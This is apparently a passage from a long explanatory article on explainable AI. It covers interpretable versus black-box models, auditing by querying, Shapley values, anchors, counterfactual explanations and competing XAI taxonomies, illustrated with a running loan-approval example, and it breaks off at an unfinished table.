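People also have to combine a model's output with facts it lacks, which is difficult if they can't see which facts it already uses. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer who had verified B's income could sensibly waive the deduction, but only if they knew about it.

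The last drawback on the list is human error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of them, around 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. This is a problem with long questionnaires more than with black boxes, since a readable model with 130 inputs would be affected just as much.

None of these premises would settle the matter if readable models were much worse at predicting. A less accurate model of disease could lead to deaths, even if it were easy to understand. Selvaraju and colleagues assume that readability and accuracy trade off, and their results include an example. Unlike their method, Grad-CAM, the earlier method CAM required a change to the network's architecture, which raised its error rate on a standard image test from 30.38% to 33.40%.

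Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, especially for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found mistakes in the data, and fixing those helped far more than changing the algorithm. A list of three if–then rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted a readable model that performed as well as a black box and won a prize.

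Rudin also offers a hypothesis for why we might expect this. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that come close to the best achievable accuracy. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, which makes the set large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model.

The loan model is an example. Its surrogate, which lacks the deduction, matches at least 99.5% of its decisions, so their accuracy can differ by at most half a percentage point. Yet they disagree about B, so near-equal accuracy doesn't make two models interchangeable for an unusual applicant. Someone has to decide whether the model should keep the deduction.

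The evidence since then mostly supports Rudin on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining gap could matter in medicine. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) favours more flexible generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. A purely additive model could not represent the bank's deduction, because that depends on two features at once. Adding a term for the pair would fix this but make the model less simple.

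Two newer interpretable designs are nearly as accurate as black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built to be interpretable, scored slightly below two strong tree-based models on one dataset and level with every black-box baseline on two others. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that makes each prediction by taking a weighted average of past outcomes. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the black box it was based on. A loan officer could see which past customers had counted towards a refusal, though a neural network would still compute how similar the customers were. Both results come from the methods' own developers, so Rudin's warning that researchers tune their own methods harder than competing ones applies here too.

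Readability has other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious.

For tabular data, then, anyone who claims to need a black box should have to show that they do. Rudin proposes two rules of this kind. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would only require sellers of a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task, which takes little effort and would expose many unnecessary black boxes. The case is much weaker for images and text. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples and are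 about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But these classifiers are still deep networks, and no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

### What an outsider can establish by querying

Applicants, journalists and many auditors can't choose the model, and often they can only send it inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this *black-box access* and distinguishes it from *white-box access* to everything inside the model and *outside-the-box access* to information such as its training data and documentation.

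Queries are good for proving that a behavior occurs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because querying the system shows how it actually behaves. If the system approved B with an older account, that would prove that account age mattered, even if the bank's brochure said otherwise.

Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault never occurs. Random sampling can still put a limit on how common it is. If 1,000 randomly chosen applications turn up no case of the fault, an auditor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in 1,000 applicants. The sample could still miss a rarer fault, or one that affects only people unlike those in it.

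Queries also don't show where a behaviour comes from. The model may have learned the 70-point deduction, or an employee may have added it afterwards as a fraud rule, and every application would get the same score either way. If the bank returns only "approved" or "refused", the outsider also can't read the size of the deduction from the answers. An outsider can estimate slopes from many slightly altered inputs, but Casper and colleagues consider this inefficient compared with reading them directly.

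The model's owner may also cheat. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. LIME is vulnerable to a similar trick because many of its samples don't look like real data. A system that recognised those samples could apply a harmless rule to them and a different rule to real customers.

Even with full access to the model, an auditor couldn't tell whether the deduction is justified without outside-the-box access to the bank's records of past loans.

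## The forms an explanation can take

The bank could explain B's refusal with a table of numbers, a rule, a sentence or a chart. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts the methods from more than 200 articles into five formats: numerical, rules, textual, visual and mixed. The mixed format covers combinations of the other four and methods whose format depends on the data. Vilone and Longo recommend rules for developers, who need an accurate account of the model's logic, and say that lay users prefer a story about which inputs mattered most. Numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand.

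An explanation's format is separate from its content. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. Those numbers can appear in a table, a bar chart, a heat map over a photograph, or a sentence that names the largest. Vilone and Longo put integrated gradients under "visual" and SHAP, a method described below, under "numerical", although both produce feature attributions. Bodria and colleagues sort methods mainly by content, into categories such as feature importance, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals. A better display can make an explanation easier to read without correcting errors in its content.

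### Numbers

A popular way to calculate feature attributions comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* divides a cost among people who share a service. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how this carries over to models: the features take the place of the people, and the model's output takes the place of the cost. For feature *i* in the set of all features *N*, the value is

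φ*ᵢ* = the sum over all sets *S* of other features of [|*S*|! × (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)).

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are "present", and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, measuring how much the output changes when feature *i* is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

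A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide how to treat an absent feature. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, absent features take their values from a baseline. With applicant A as the baseline, the calculation starts from A's application, which scores 60, and replaces A's values with B's one by one until it has B's full application, which scores 40.

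| Order of replacement | Income | Missed payments | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payments, account | +40 | +10 | −70 |
| Income, account, missed payments | +40 | +10 | −70 |
| Missed payments, income, account | +40 | +10 | −70 |
| Missed payments, account, income | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Account, income, missed payments | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Account, missed payments, income | −30 | +10 | 0 |
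| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+5** | **+10** | **−35** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For account age, the four possible sets of other features have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The new account subtracts 70 points only if B's income has already replaced A's, so its value is −70 × (1/6 + 1/3) = −35. The three values add up to −20, which is the whole difference between A and B.

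These numbers correctly point to the new account, but the +5 for income is easy to misread. The method splits the 70-point deduction equally between the two features that jointly cause it, so income gets 40 points for being higher than A's and loses 35 for its half of the deduction. An income of 100 would have raised B's score by 60 points, though B might conclude from the +5 that income hardly mattered. An older account would have added 70 points, not 35. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as the effects of changing a feature.

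One number per feature cannot represent a combination of features. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who identifies a creature as a bee because it has six legs and four wings. The person would accept that it was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. There is no obvious way to say how much of the belief depends on the legs and how much on the wings.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced *SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations), which replaces the single baseline with an average. It defines *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in *S*. Lundberg and Lee list three desirable properties:

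- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its contribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, with its usual weights, can violate local accuracy or consistency. With different weights, LIME's regression produces Shapley values, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. For the loan model with A as the baseline, Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula that must give 60 for A and 40 for B, and weights the six mixtures of their features equally. The coefficients are again +5, +10 and −35.

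An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, which is 8 combinations for the loan model but about a quadrillion for a model with 50 features, so software usually estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several approaches, including sampling the combinations and using shortcuts for particular classes of model.

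The proof of uniqueness applies only once someone has chosen a definition of "absent". Sundararajan and Najmi show that different definitions give very different results. They trained a linear model on records from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. When they calculated expected outputs from the training data, the other seven features also received credit because they were correlated with features the model did use, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. An auditor checking whether a model used gender could reach the wrong conclusion from the version based on expected outputs.

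The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the bank's applicants have an average income of 50 and otherwise have the proportions used earlier for partial dependence. If we use each applicant as a baseline and average the results, B's contributions are −1.6 for income, +5 for missed payments and −33.1 for account age, so income now counts slightly against B. Both calculations are correct, and which one is useful depends on the outcome B expected instead.

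Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Attributions suit analysts who need to compare thousands of cases and who know which baseline produced the numbers. An applicant who receives one set of numbers cannot tell how much they depend on the method.

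### Rules

A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output. One rule that covers B is that the model refuses an application if the account is under a year old and income is above 100 but below 140. The rule has no exceptions, because even applicants with a clean payment record score below 50 if they meet these conditions. Unlike the Shapley values, the rule shows that the new account and the income matter together. A loan officer can also see which other applicants it applies to.

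Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed a method that finds such rules by querying the model. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the input meets and that nearly guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe it:

- **Precision:** the share of altered inputs meeting the conditions that get the same output as the original.
- **Coverage:** the share of all altered inputs that meet the conditions.

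The search looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, keeps the one with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule reaches the threshold. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard software looks for the shortest rule that reaches the threshold, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

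A rule can meet the threshold and still have exceptions. Suppose the bank refuses 96% of applicants who have a new account and an income above 100. That simpler rule then qualifies as an anchor for B, so the search can stop without adding the upper limit of 140. A new customer with an income of 150 and no missed payments would expect a refusal after reading the rule, but the model would approve them.

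Even so, people can see where a rule applies, which is an important advantage over LIME's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". The anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", so it doesn't cover the other sentence. In their user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations.

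Anchors for a model of loans on the website Lending Club varied in length. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the rule also had to specify the loan amount. Ribeiro and colleagues note that cases near a decision boundary may need longer rules, which are harder to read. An anchor also gives no information about cases outside it, so B cannot infer from the rule that an older account would have brought approval.

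### Text

Any of these explanations can be put into words. A template could turn the rule into "We refused your application because your account is under a year old and your income is between 100,000 and 140,000 euros." It could turn the Shapley values into "We refused your application mainly because your account is new. Your income counted slightly in your favour." Both versions are equally fluent, but the one based on Shapley values leaves out half the cause. Text suits a letter to an applicant because it needs no training to read, but this also makes the applicant unlikely to question how the bank arrived at the explanation.

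An explanation that uses the word "because" can also rest on a weak connection. Vilone and Longo describe a smart kitchen that estimates people's moods. Its explanation might be that someone is sad because they are eating chocolate, which people do 50% more often when sad than in other moods. The figure comes from comparing similar past cases, so the reason given for the estimate is a correlation in the data.

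In other systems, a neural network writes the sentence. One produces explanations such as "This is a Brewer Blackbird because this is a blackbird with a white eye", followed by a description of the beak. Its developers trained it to write sentences that fit the image and are specific to the species. Neither goal requires the classifier to have used the eye. (When a language model explains its own answer, the same doubt arises in a different form.)

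A safer approach for text classifiers is to select words from the input instead of writing new ones. Vilone and Longo describe a method that extracts a *rationale*, a piece of the text that leads to the same prediction as the whole. Anyone with access to the model can check a rationale by submitting it alone.

### Pictures

An attribution for a photograph may contain a number for every pixel, so a heat map is the only practical way to show it. Heat maps are good for revealing that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. Vilone and Longo describe a method that groups the heat maps of many images to find unusual patterns, such as a classifier's reliance on the rider to identify a horse. A developer who saw this would know to test the classifier on horses without riders.

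Heat maps can also look more or less convincing for reasons unrelated to how the model reached its prediction. Maps based on gradients often highlight scattered pixels that seem random to a person, and a method called SmoothGrad averages several maps to produce a cleaner one. Sarpong and Commey note that attackers can alter an input to make the map show almost anything while barely changing the prediction.

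For B, a bar chart of the Shapley values would show a long bar for account age and a very short one for income. It would be quicker to read than the table but would mislead in the same way. A graph of B's score at different incomes would be more informative, because B could see that their income fell between two ranges in which the application would have succeeded.

### Examples

A bank can also explain a decision by showing similar ones. Suppose its records include these past customers.

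| Customer | Income | Missed payments | Account | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 118 | 0 | New | 39 | Refused |
| D | 99 | 0 | New | 99.5 | Approved |
| E | 120 | 0 | Old | 110 | Approved |
| F | 20 | 2 | Old | 40 | Refused |

C is most similar to B. This *nearest case* shows that the bank treated B consistently, but not why it refused either. D and E are more informative, because each got the loan and differs from B in only one respect. An explanation that uses real customers also avoids describing a kind of applicant who doesn't exist, though the bank would have to protect those customers' privacy.

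The result depends on how the method measures similarity. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe methods that use the trained model itself to find the most similar training cases. A crude version would compare only the scores and match B with F, who also scored 40 but for entirely different reasons. Vilone and Longo describe a more careful version for neural networks, which compares the values inside the network and shows the three training cases with the closest values.

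*Prototypes* are examples chosen to represent a whole class, such as a typical refused applicant. One method that Vilone and Longo describe looks for the smallest set of prototypes that captures the structure of each class without placing prototypes of different classes close together. Prototypes give a newcomer a quick picture of what the model does. They are less useful to B, since a short list of typical refused applicants would probably consist of people with low incomes and several missed payments.

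Examples work because people can infer a general rule from a few cases, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) notes about counterfactuals. But they may infer the wrong one. Someone who saw only B, C and D might decide that the bank refuses everyone with an income above 100, and would need to see E to learn that account age also mattered.

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these statements as a way to explain decisions to the people affected without describing the model's internal logic. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Two counterfactuals for B are:

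- If the account had been over a year old, B would have scored 110 and got the loan.
- If B's income had been 100 instead of 120, B would have scored 100 and got the loan.

The one about the account is useful advice because B can wait and reapply, as long as the bank keeps the same model and B's other circumstances don't change.

The one about income means that the bank would have approved B's loan if B had earned less. This is useful to an auditor because it proves that the model penalises a higher income for at least one applicant when everything else is equal. The auditor can then ask the bank what evidence supports the deduction, and B could use the same fact to contest the refusal. But it is poor advice, because B would have to either give up 20,000 euros a year, which would make the loan harder to repay, or understate the income on the form, which would be dishonest. A fraudster with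 a new account could also learn from it to claim an income of no more than 100.

An auditor can't treat a counterfactual that doesn't mention race as evidence that the model ignores race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For the two Black students in their example, the counterfactuals changed both race and exam score, which showed that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, even though the same model made their predictions.

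To find counterfactuals automatically, Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the altered one, *y*′ is the desired output, and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalises an output that misses the target, and the distance penalises large changes. In practice, the search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

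*d*(*x*, *x*′) = the sum over all features *k* of |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*,

where MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people in the data from the median value of feature *k*. Dividing by it makes changes in different units comparable. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to leave most features unchanged.

For the law students, the search with plain squared distances assigned impossible values to race, such as 0.3, when only 0 and 1 had a meaning. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores by plausible amounts.

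For B, *f* is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the target is 1. Suppose B's account is two months old and the MAD of income is 10. Lowering B's income to 100 and raising it to 140 are then both a distance of 20/10 = 2, so the formula gives the same distance for earning 20,000 euros less as for earning 20,000 more. The "closest" counterfactual for B also depends on the bank's other customers. Waiting ten months is a distance of 0.25 if the MAD of account age is 40 months, but 2.5 if the bank is new and the MAD is only 4 months.

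Many changes can reverse the same decision, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points. *DCFO* (2025) points out that near-duplicates add nothing, as when a bank tells B that an income of 100, 99 or 98 would have been enough. Its method divides the possible inputs into regions and accepts at most one counterfactual from each.

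Someone must still choose among the alternatives. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that measures of a counterfactual's quality often conflict. It describes discarding any option that another option beats or equals on every measure, and letting a person choose from the rest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can generate a single counterfactual suitable for contesting a decision. It proposes letting the affected person query the model repeatedly, so B could test whatever seemed suspicious. However, this involves a trade-off with privacy, and people may not know what evidence to look for.

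Counterfactuals also differ in what they guarantee. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one, which gives new values that would change the decision in this particular case, such as "an income of 100." A stronger type identifies a part of the input where any change would change the decision. B's new account qualifies if the model records accounts only as new or old, but B's income does not, because the model would still refuse B at an income of 130.

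Amgoud and Cooper also prove that some desirable properties are incompatible. For instance, no method can always find an answer, mention only the values that changed, and guarantee that those values would change the decision for anyone who had them. An income of 140 would get B the loan, but a new customer with the same income and one missed payment would score 40.

### Simplified models

A simplified model lets people work out answers for themselves. For applicants with a new account and an income above 100, the loan model reduces to

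Score = −20 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments.

B could use this to calculate that an income of 140 would be enough, or 160 after one missed payment. Mittelstadt and colleagues call such models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because a person can use one formula to answer many what-if questions.

The formula is exact for the applicants it covers but badly wrong for others. For example, it gives A a score of −10 instead of 60. It leaves out account age because it applies only to new accounts. Unless the explanation states this condition, B would get a correct formula that omits the main reason for the refusal.

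Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between how simple such a model is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is. B's formula is simple and exact, but it applies to only 1 applicant in 200. The surrogate fitted to all applicants is just as simple and covers everyone, but it predicts that B will get the loan. Both are useful to an engineer who has tested where each formula fails. The counterfactual about the account is more useful to someone who only wants to know what to do about one refusal.

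## Why taxonomies classify the same method differently

LIME fits a simple formula near one input, and the formula's coefficients score the features. It therefore counts as both a simplified model and a feature attribution method, and published taxonomies place it differently. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss taxonomies. Two classify LIME as a surrogate model, another as "explanation by simplification", and another as feature importance.

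All these labels are accurate, and "simplification" is another name for the surrogate category. Speith finds that name misleading because readers may think the method simplifies the original model.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Most of the eleven papers distinguish local from global methods, model-agnostic from model-specific methods, and ante-hoc from post-hoc methods. They form their other categories in different ways, and Speith identifies four approaches.

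Some taxonomies classify methods by their *functioning*, or how they get information out of the model. A method may perturb the inputs, use the model's structure (such as its gradients), alter the architecture, or combine explanations from other methods into a "meta-explanation". Other taxonomies classify methods by their *result*, which may be feature importance, a surrogate or a set of examples. Speith suggests sorting by functioning for people who develop methods and by result for people who need a method for an application, since the latter usually know what kind of explanation their users want.

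A *conceptual* taxonomy classifies each method by several separate properties, such as whether it is local or global and the format of its output. Adding a property doesn't change how methods are classified by the others.

A *mixed* taxonomy first divides methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, and the post-hoc ones into model-agnostic and model-specific. It then sorts them into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. These last four categories overlap because they describe different aspects of a method, and LIME fits all of them. Two of the four mixed taxonomies have no category for visual or local explanations among the model-specific methods, although Grad-CAM is model-specific and draws a heat map for a single image.

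Speith considers mixed taxonomies the best choice for newcomers because they cover so many methods, but also warns that they make the categories look mutually exclusive when they are not. This problem seems to weaken the recommendation, because newcomers are the least likely to notice the overlap.

### What lies behind the conflicting labels

Speith tabulates how the taxonomies classify seven popular methods. The conflicts have several different causes.

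| Method | Labels in different taxonomies | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature-oriented; feature relevance; feature importance | Three names for one category |
| LIME | Surrogate; simplification; feature importance | Two names for one category, plus a second true description |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local; example-based | One label gives the scope, the other the result |
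| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based; local perturbation | The method does both |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based; uses structure | The method does both |

The counterfactual about B's account is local because it concerns one decision. It is also an example because it describes a hypothetical applicant who is just like B but has an older account.

The last two rows come from taxonomies that classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for the actual input with its activity for a reference input, then passes the differences back through the layers to the features, so it needs both a second input and the network's structure.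 Integrated gradients also needs both, because it calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs. The two groups probably agree about how both methods work, but their taxonomies each allow only one label where two would be correct.

### Søgaard's objections

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of those methods inconsistently. Most call LIME local, for example, but one calls it both local and global. Analysts can average LIME's results over many cases to describe the whole model, but Søgaard points out that they can do this with any local method, so it is no reason to change the label.

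A label is redundant when another label implies it. For instance, all model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, because building explanations into a model requires control over its design. A taxonomy is incomplete if some methods fit none of its categories. One with only gradient-based and perturbation-based categories has no place for methods that inspect a network's *attention weights*, which control how much the network draws on each part of a text.

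Søgaard also doubts that "model-agnostic" has a stable meaning. A method might work on every kind of model known today and fail on a kind invented next year.

The objection to "post-hoc" is that it has two meanings. A local method is post-hoc if it runs after the model has produced an output, while a global method is post-hoc if it runs after training. An easy fix is to use the term only for methods applied after training. LIME still qualifies, because it explains the outputs of a trained model. A few borderline cases remain, such as TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples from snapshots of the model taken during training.

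Søgaard would also exclude the form of the output from the classification, because it is independent of the method. On this view, Vilone and Longo's five formats classify how explanations are presented rather than the methods that produce them.

### Testing Søgaard's replacement on TCAV

Søgaard's own taxonomy has two dimensions. A method is *global* if it has to fit something to a representative sample of data, and *local* if it can work on a single case. It is *backward* if it passes quantities such as gradients back through the network, and *forward* if it only runs inputs through the network in the usual direction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are both local and backward, which removes the disagreement about how to classify them. LIME is local and forward.

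TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is harder to classify. It measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that a person has chosen, even if the concept is not one of the input features. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would take these steps.

1. Run pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures through the network, and record the values in one of its layers.
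2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of values. The direction that leads from "random" towards "stripes" is the *concept activation vector*, *v*.
3. For each photograph *x* of a zebra, calculate how quickly the zebra score rises with a small step in that direction.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The quantity in step 3 is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

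where *a*(*x*) stands for the layer's values for the photograph and *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. If *S*(*x*) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A bank that used a neural network could test for the concept "likely fraud" in the same way, starting from applications that its staff had flagged as suspicious.

In Speith's comparison, one taxonomy calls TCAV a concept model and another calls it a meta-explanation. The first label refers to the concepts TCAV uses to explain the network, and the second presumably reflects step 4, which combines many individual results.

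TCAV is also hard to classify as local or global, because step 3 concerns one photograph and step 4 concerns all the photographs. It is global under Søgaard's rule, because step 2 fits a classifier to a sample that has to represent the concept.

The other dimension, forward versus backward, works less well. Søgaard defines any method with a backward component as backward, so concept activation should be backward because step 3 uses a gradient. But a footnote lists it among the forward methods. That label would be correct for steps 1 and 2 alone, so the classification depends on which steps count as part of the method.

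LIME is a more serious problem for Søgaard's formal definition, which makes a method global if any part of it fits parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample. One of the definition's examples is a linear approximation, which LIME fits, so LIME is global on a literal reading. It counts as local only if the sample has to be representative of the data, because LIME can make its own sample by varying a single input.

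Whether LIME is local matters because Søgaard argues that local methods simply read off values, so only global methods can be unfaithful to the model. But LIME's estimate of how income affected B's score changed sign depending on how widely it sampled, so if LIME is local, local methods can be unfaithful too.

Counterfactuals are also hard to classify. Søgaard's paper classifies contrastive methods, which explain an outcome by comparing it with another case, as local. But Søgaard's 2021 book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, treats contrastive explanations as outside the taxonomy, according to Chrysostomou's review of the same title.

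### Allowing several labels

Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy, which adds functioning and result to the separate questions of the conceptual approach. A method can have more than one label under the same question. In this taxonomy, LIME is local, model-agnostic and based on perturbation, and its result is both a surrogate and a measure of feature relevance. Integrated gradients can count as using both perturbation and structure.

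This would remove most of the conflicts in the table, but people would still have to agree on how to apply the labels. Speith puts the results of both TCAV and counterfactual explanations under feature relevance. Counterfactuals fit this label poorly, because telling B that an older account would have been approved doesn't measure how relevant each feature was. Speith acknowledges the difference and suggests subcategories.

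Speith also considers adding fidelity as a dimension, since it matters more when the stakes are higher. But a method's fidelity varies from case to case. The bank's global surrogate, for instance, is exact for almost everyone but badly wrong about B.

The second remedy is a searchable database with a full set of labels for every method. Sokol and Flach had already taken a step in this direction with "explainability fact sheets", which describe a method on more than 30 dimensions and make finer distinctions than most taxonomies, such as a cohort level between local and global. But even if each dimension were only a yes-or-no question, 30 of them would allow more than a billion combinations of answers, so almost every method would end up in its own category. Speith objects that so many dimensions lose the overview a taxonomy should provide, but concedes that Sokol and Flach set out to list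 attributes, not to build a taxonomy. A fact sheet is most useful to someone who has narrowed the choice to two or three methods and wants to compare them closely.

Merging existing taxonomies also produces a large one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that combined the taxonomies of earlier surveys into one it called "complete". The combined taxonomy covers the problem, the explanation method and the metrics for evaluating the method. It is a good checklist for someone writing requirements, who might otherwise forget to ask how to measure success, but it is too detailed for a quick comparison. The review's own table of example methods uses only seven criteria.

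Speith's third remedy is a decision tree in which people answer a series of questions to find a suitable method. For B, the bank might answer that the model already exists, that it wants to explain one decision, and that the applicant wants to know what to change. Those answers lead to a counterfactual explanation. An auditor examining the same model would answer the second question differently and might end up with partial dependence plots. A method can appear at the end of several branches, so nobody has to assign it to a single category. However, whoever writes the questions has to anticipate what people will need, and Speith expects different fields to require different trees.

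### Schemes from 2025

Recent publications still use different schemes. Paterakis and colleagues classify explanations by which part of a data analysis they explain: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output or the model's quality. A sixth component covers how to communicate the explanation. They argue that most existing research addresses only the output. Their scheme would help a bank notice that it had explained B's score but not the loan records behind the 70-point deduction. It is less useful for choosing between LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, because all three explain the output.

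The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a taxonomy closer to Speith's separate dimensions in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification meant partly to help organisations comply with regulations. The taxonomy has separate headings for the audience's needs, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the method's constraints. The chapter on methods has a more traditional structure, which divides post-hoc methods into local and global.

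The forms of explanation, which include "numeric", "visual" and "example-based", still overlap in some cases. For example, a table of past customers' incomes and scores is both numeric and example-based.

A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification removes some of the older ambiguities. It defines a post-hoc explanation as one that comes from analysing a model after its training or development, which avoids the double meaning that Søgaard criticised. It also distinguishes two kinds of black box. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a *closed box*, while an *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability. For example, a secret loan formula would be closed but not opaque.

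### Consistency or usefulness

Søgaard wants a taxonomy to support conclusions about whole classes of methods, which requires it to be consistent. One such conclusion is that no method in one of the four categories can be equivalent to a method in another. If so, a researcher looking for duplicate methods only has to search within each category. Chrysostomou notes that Søgaard's book identifies two methods that were developed at about the same time and turn out to be the same.

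But such a conclusion is only as reliable as the definitions behind it. Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a formula, whereas calculating them directly involves no fitting. The literal reading that makes LIME global would therefore put these two methods in different categories, even though they give B the same attributions.

People choosing a method need more than a consistent taxonomy, since an alphabetical list of methods would be consistent but wouldn't help them choose. Søgaard's local forward category includes LIME, attention weights and influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected an output. A loan officer who picked a method from this category could get coefficients, attention weights or a list of past customers. A taxonomy based on the kind of result would separate these methods, though its categories overlap.

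Inconsistent labels can still mislead someone choosing a method. If a database lists LIME only under "simplification", a search for feature-importance methods will miss it. The labels don't have to be mutually exclusive, but people who apply the same definition to the same method should agree on whether it fits. Beyond that, a taxonomy is better judged by its usefulness, which depends on the task.

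Researchers could test both qualities by asking people to label a set of methods independently and then choose one for a realistic case. Neither Speith nor Søgaard reports such a test, so Speith's advice about which taxonomy suits which reader is informed opinion.

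## What explanations are for, and for whom

A bank has to decide what its explanations should achieve before it can choose among these methods. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey by Adadi and Berrada, gives four reasons for explaining a model, which Vilone and Longo summarise as to justify, control, improve and discover. "Control" here mainly means finding flaws. Work on users and applicants adds three more purposes: setting the right level of trust, contesting a decision, and getting a different decision next time.

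Each purpose has its own condition for success.

| Purpose | The explanation succeeds if |
|---|---|
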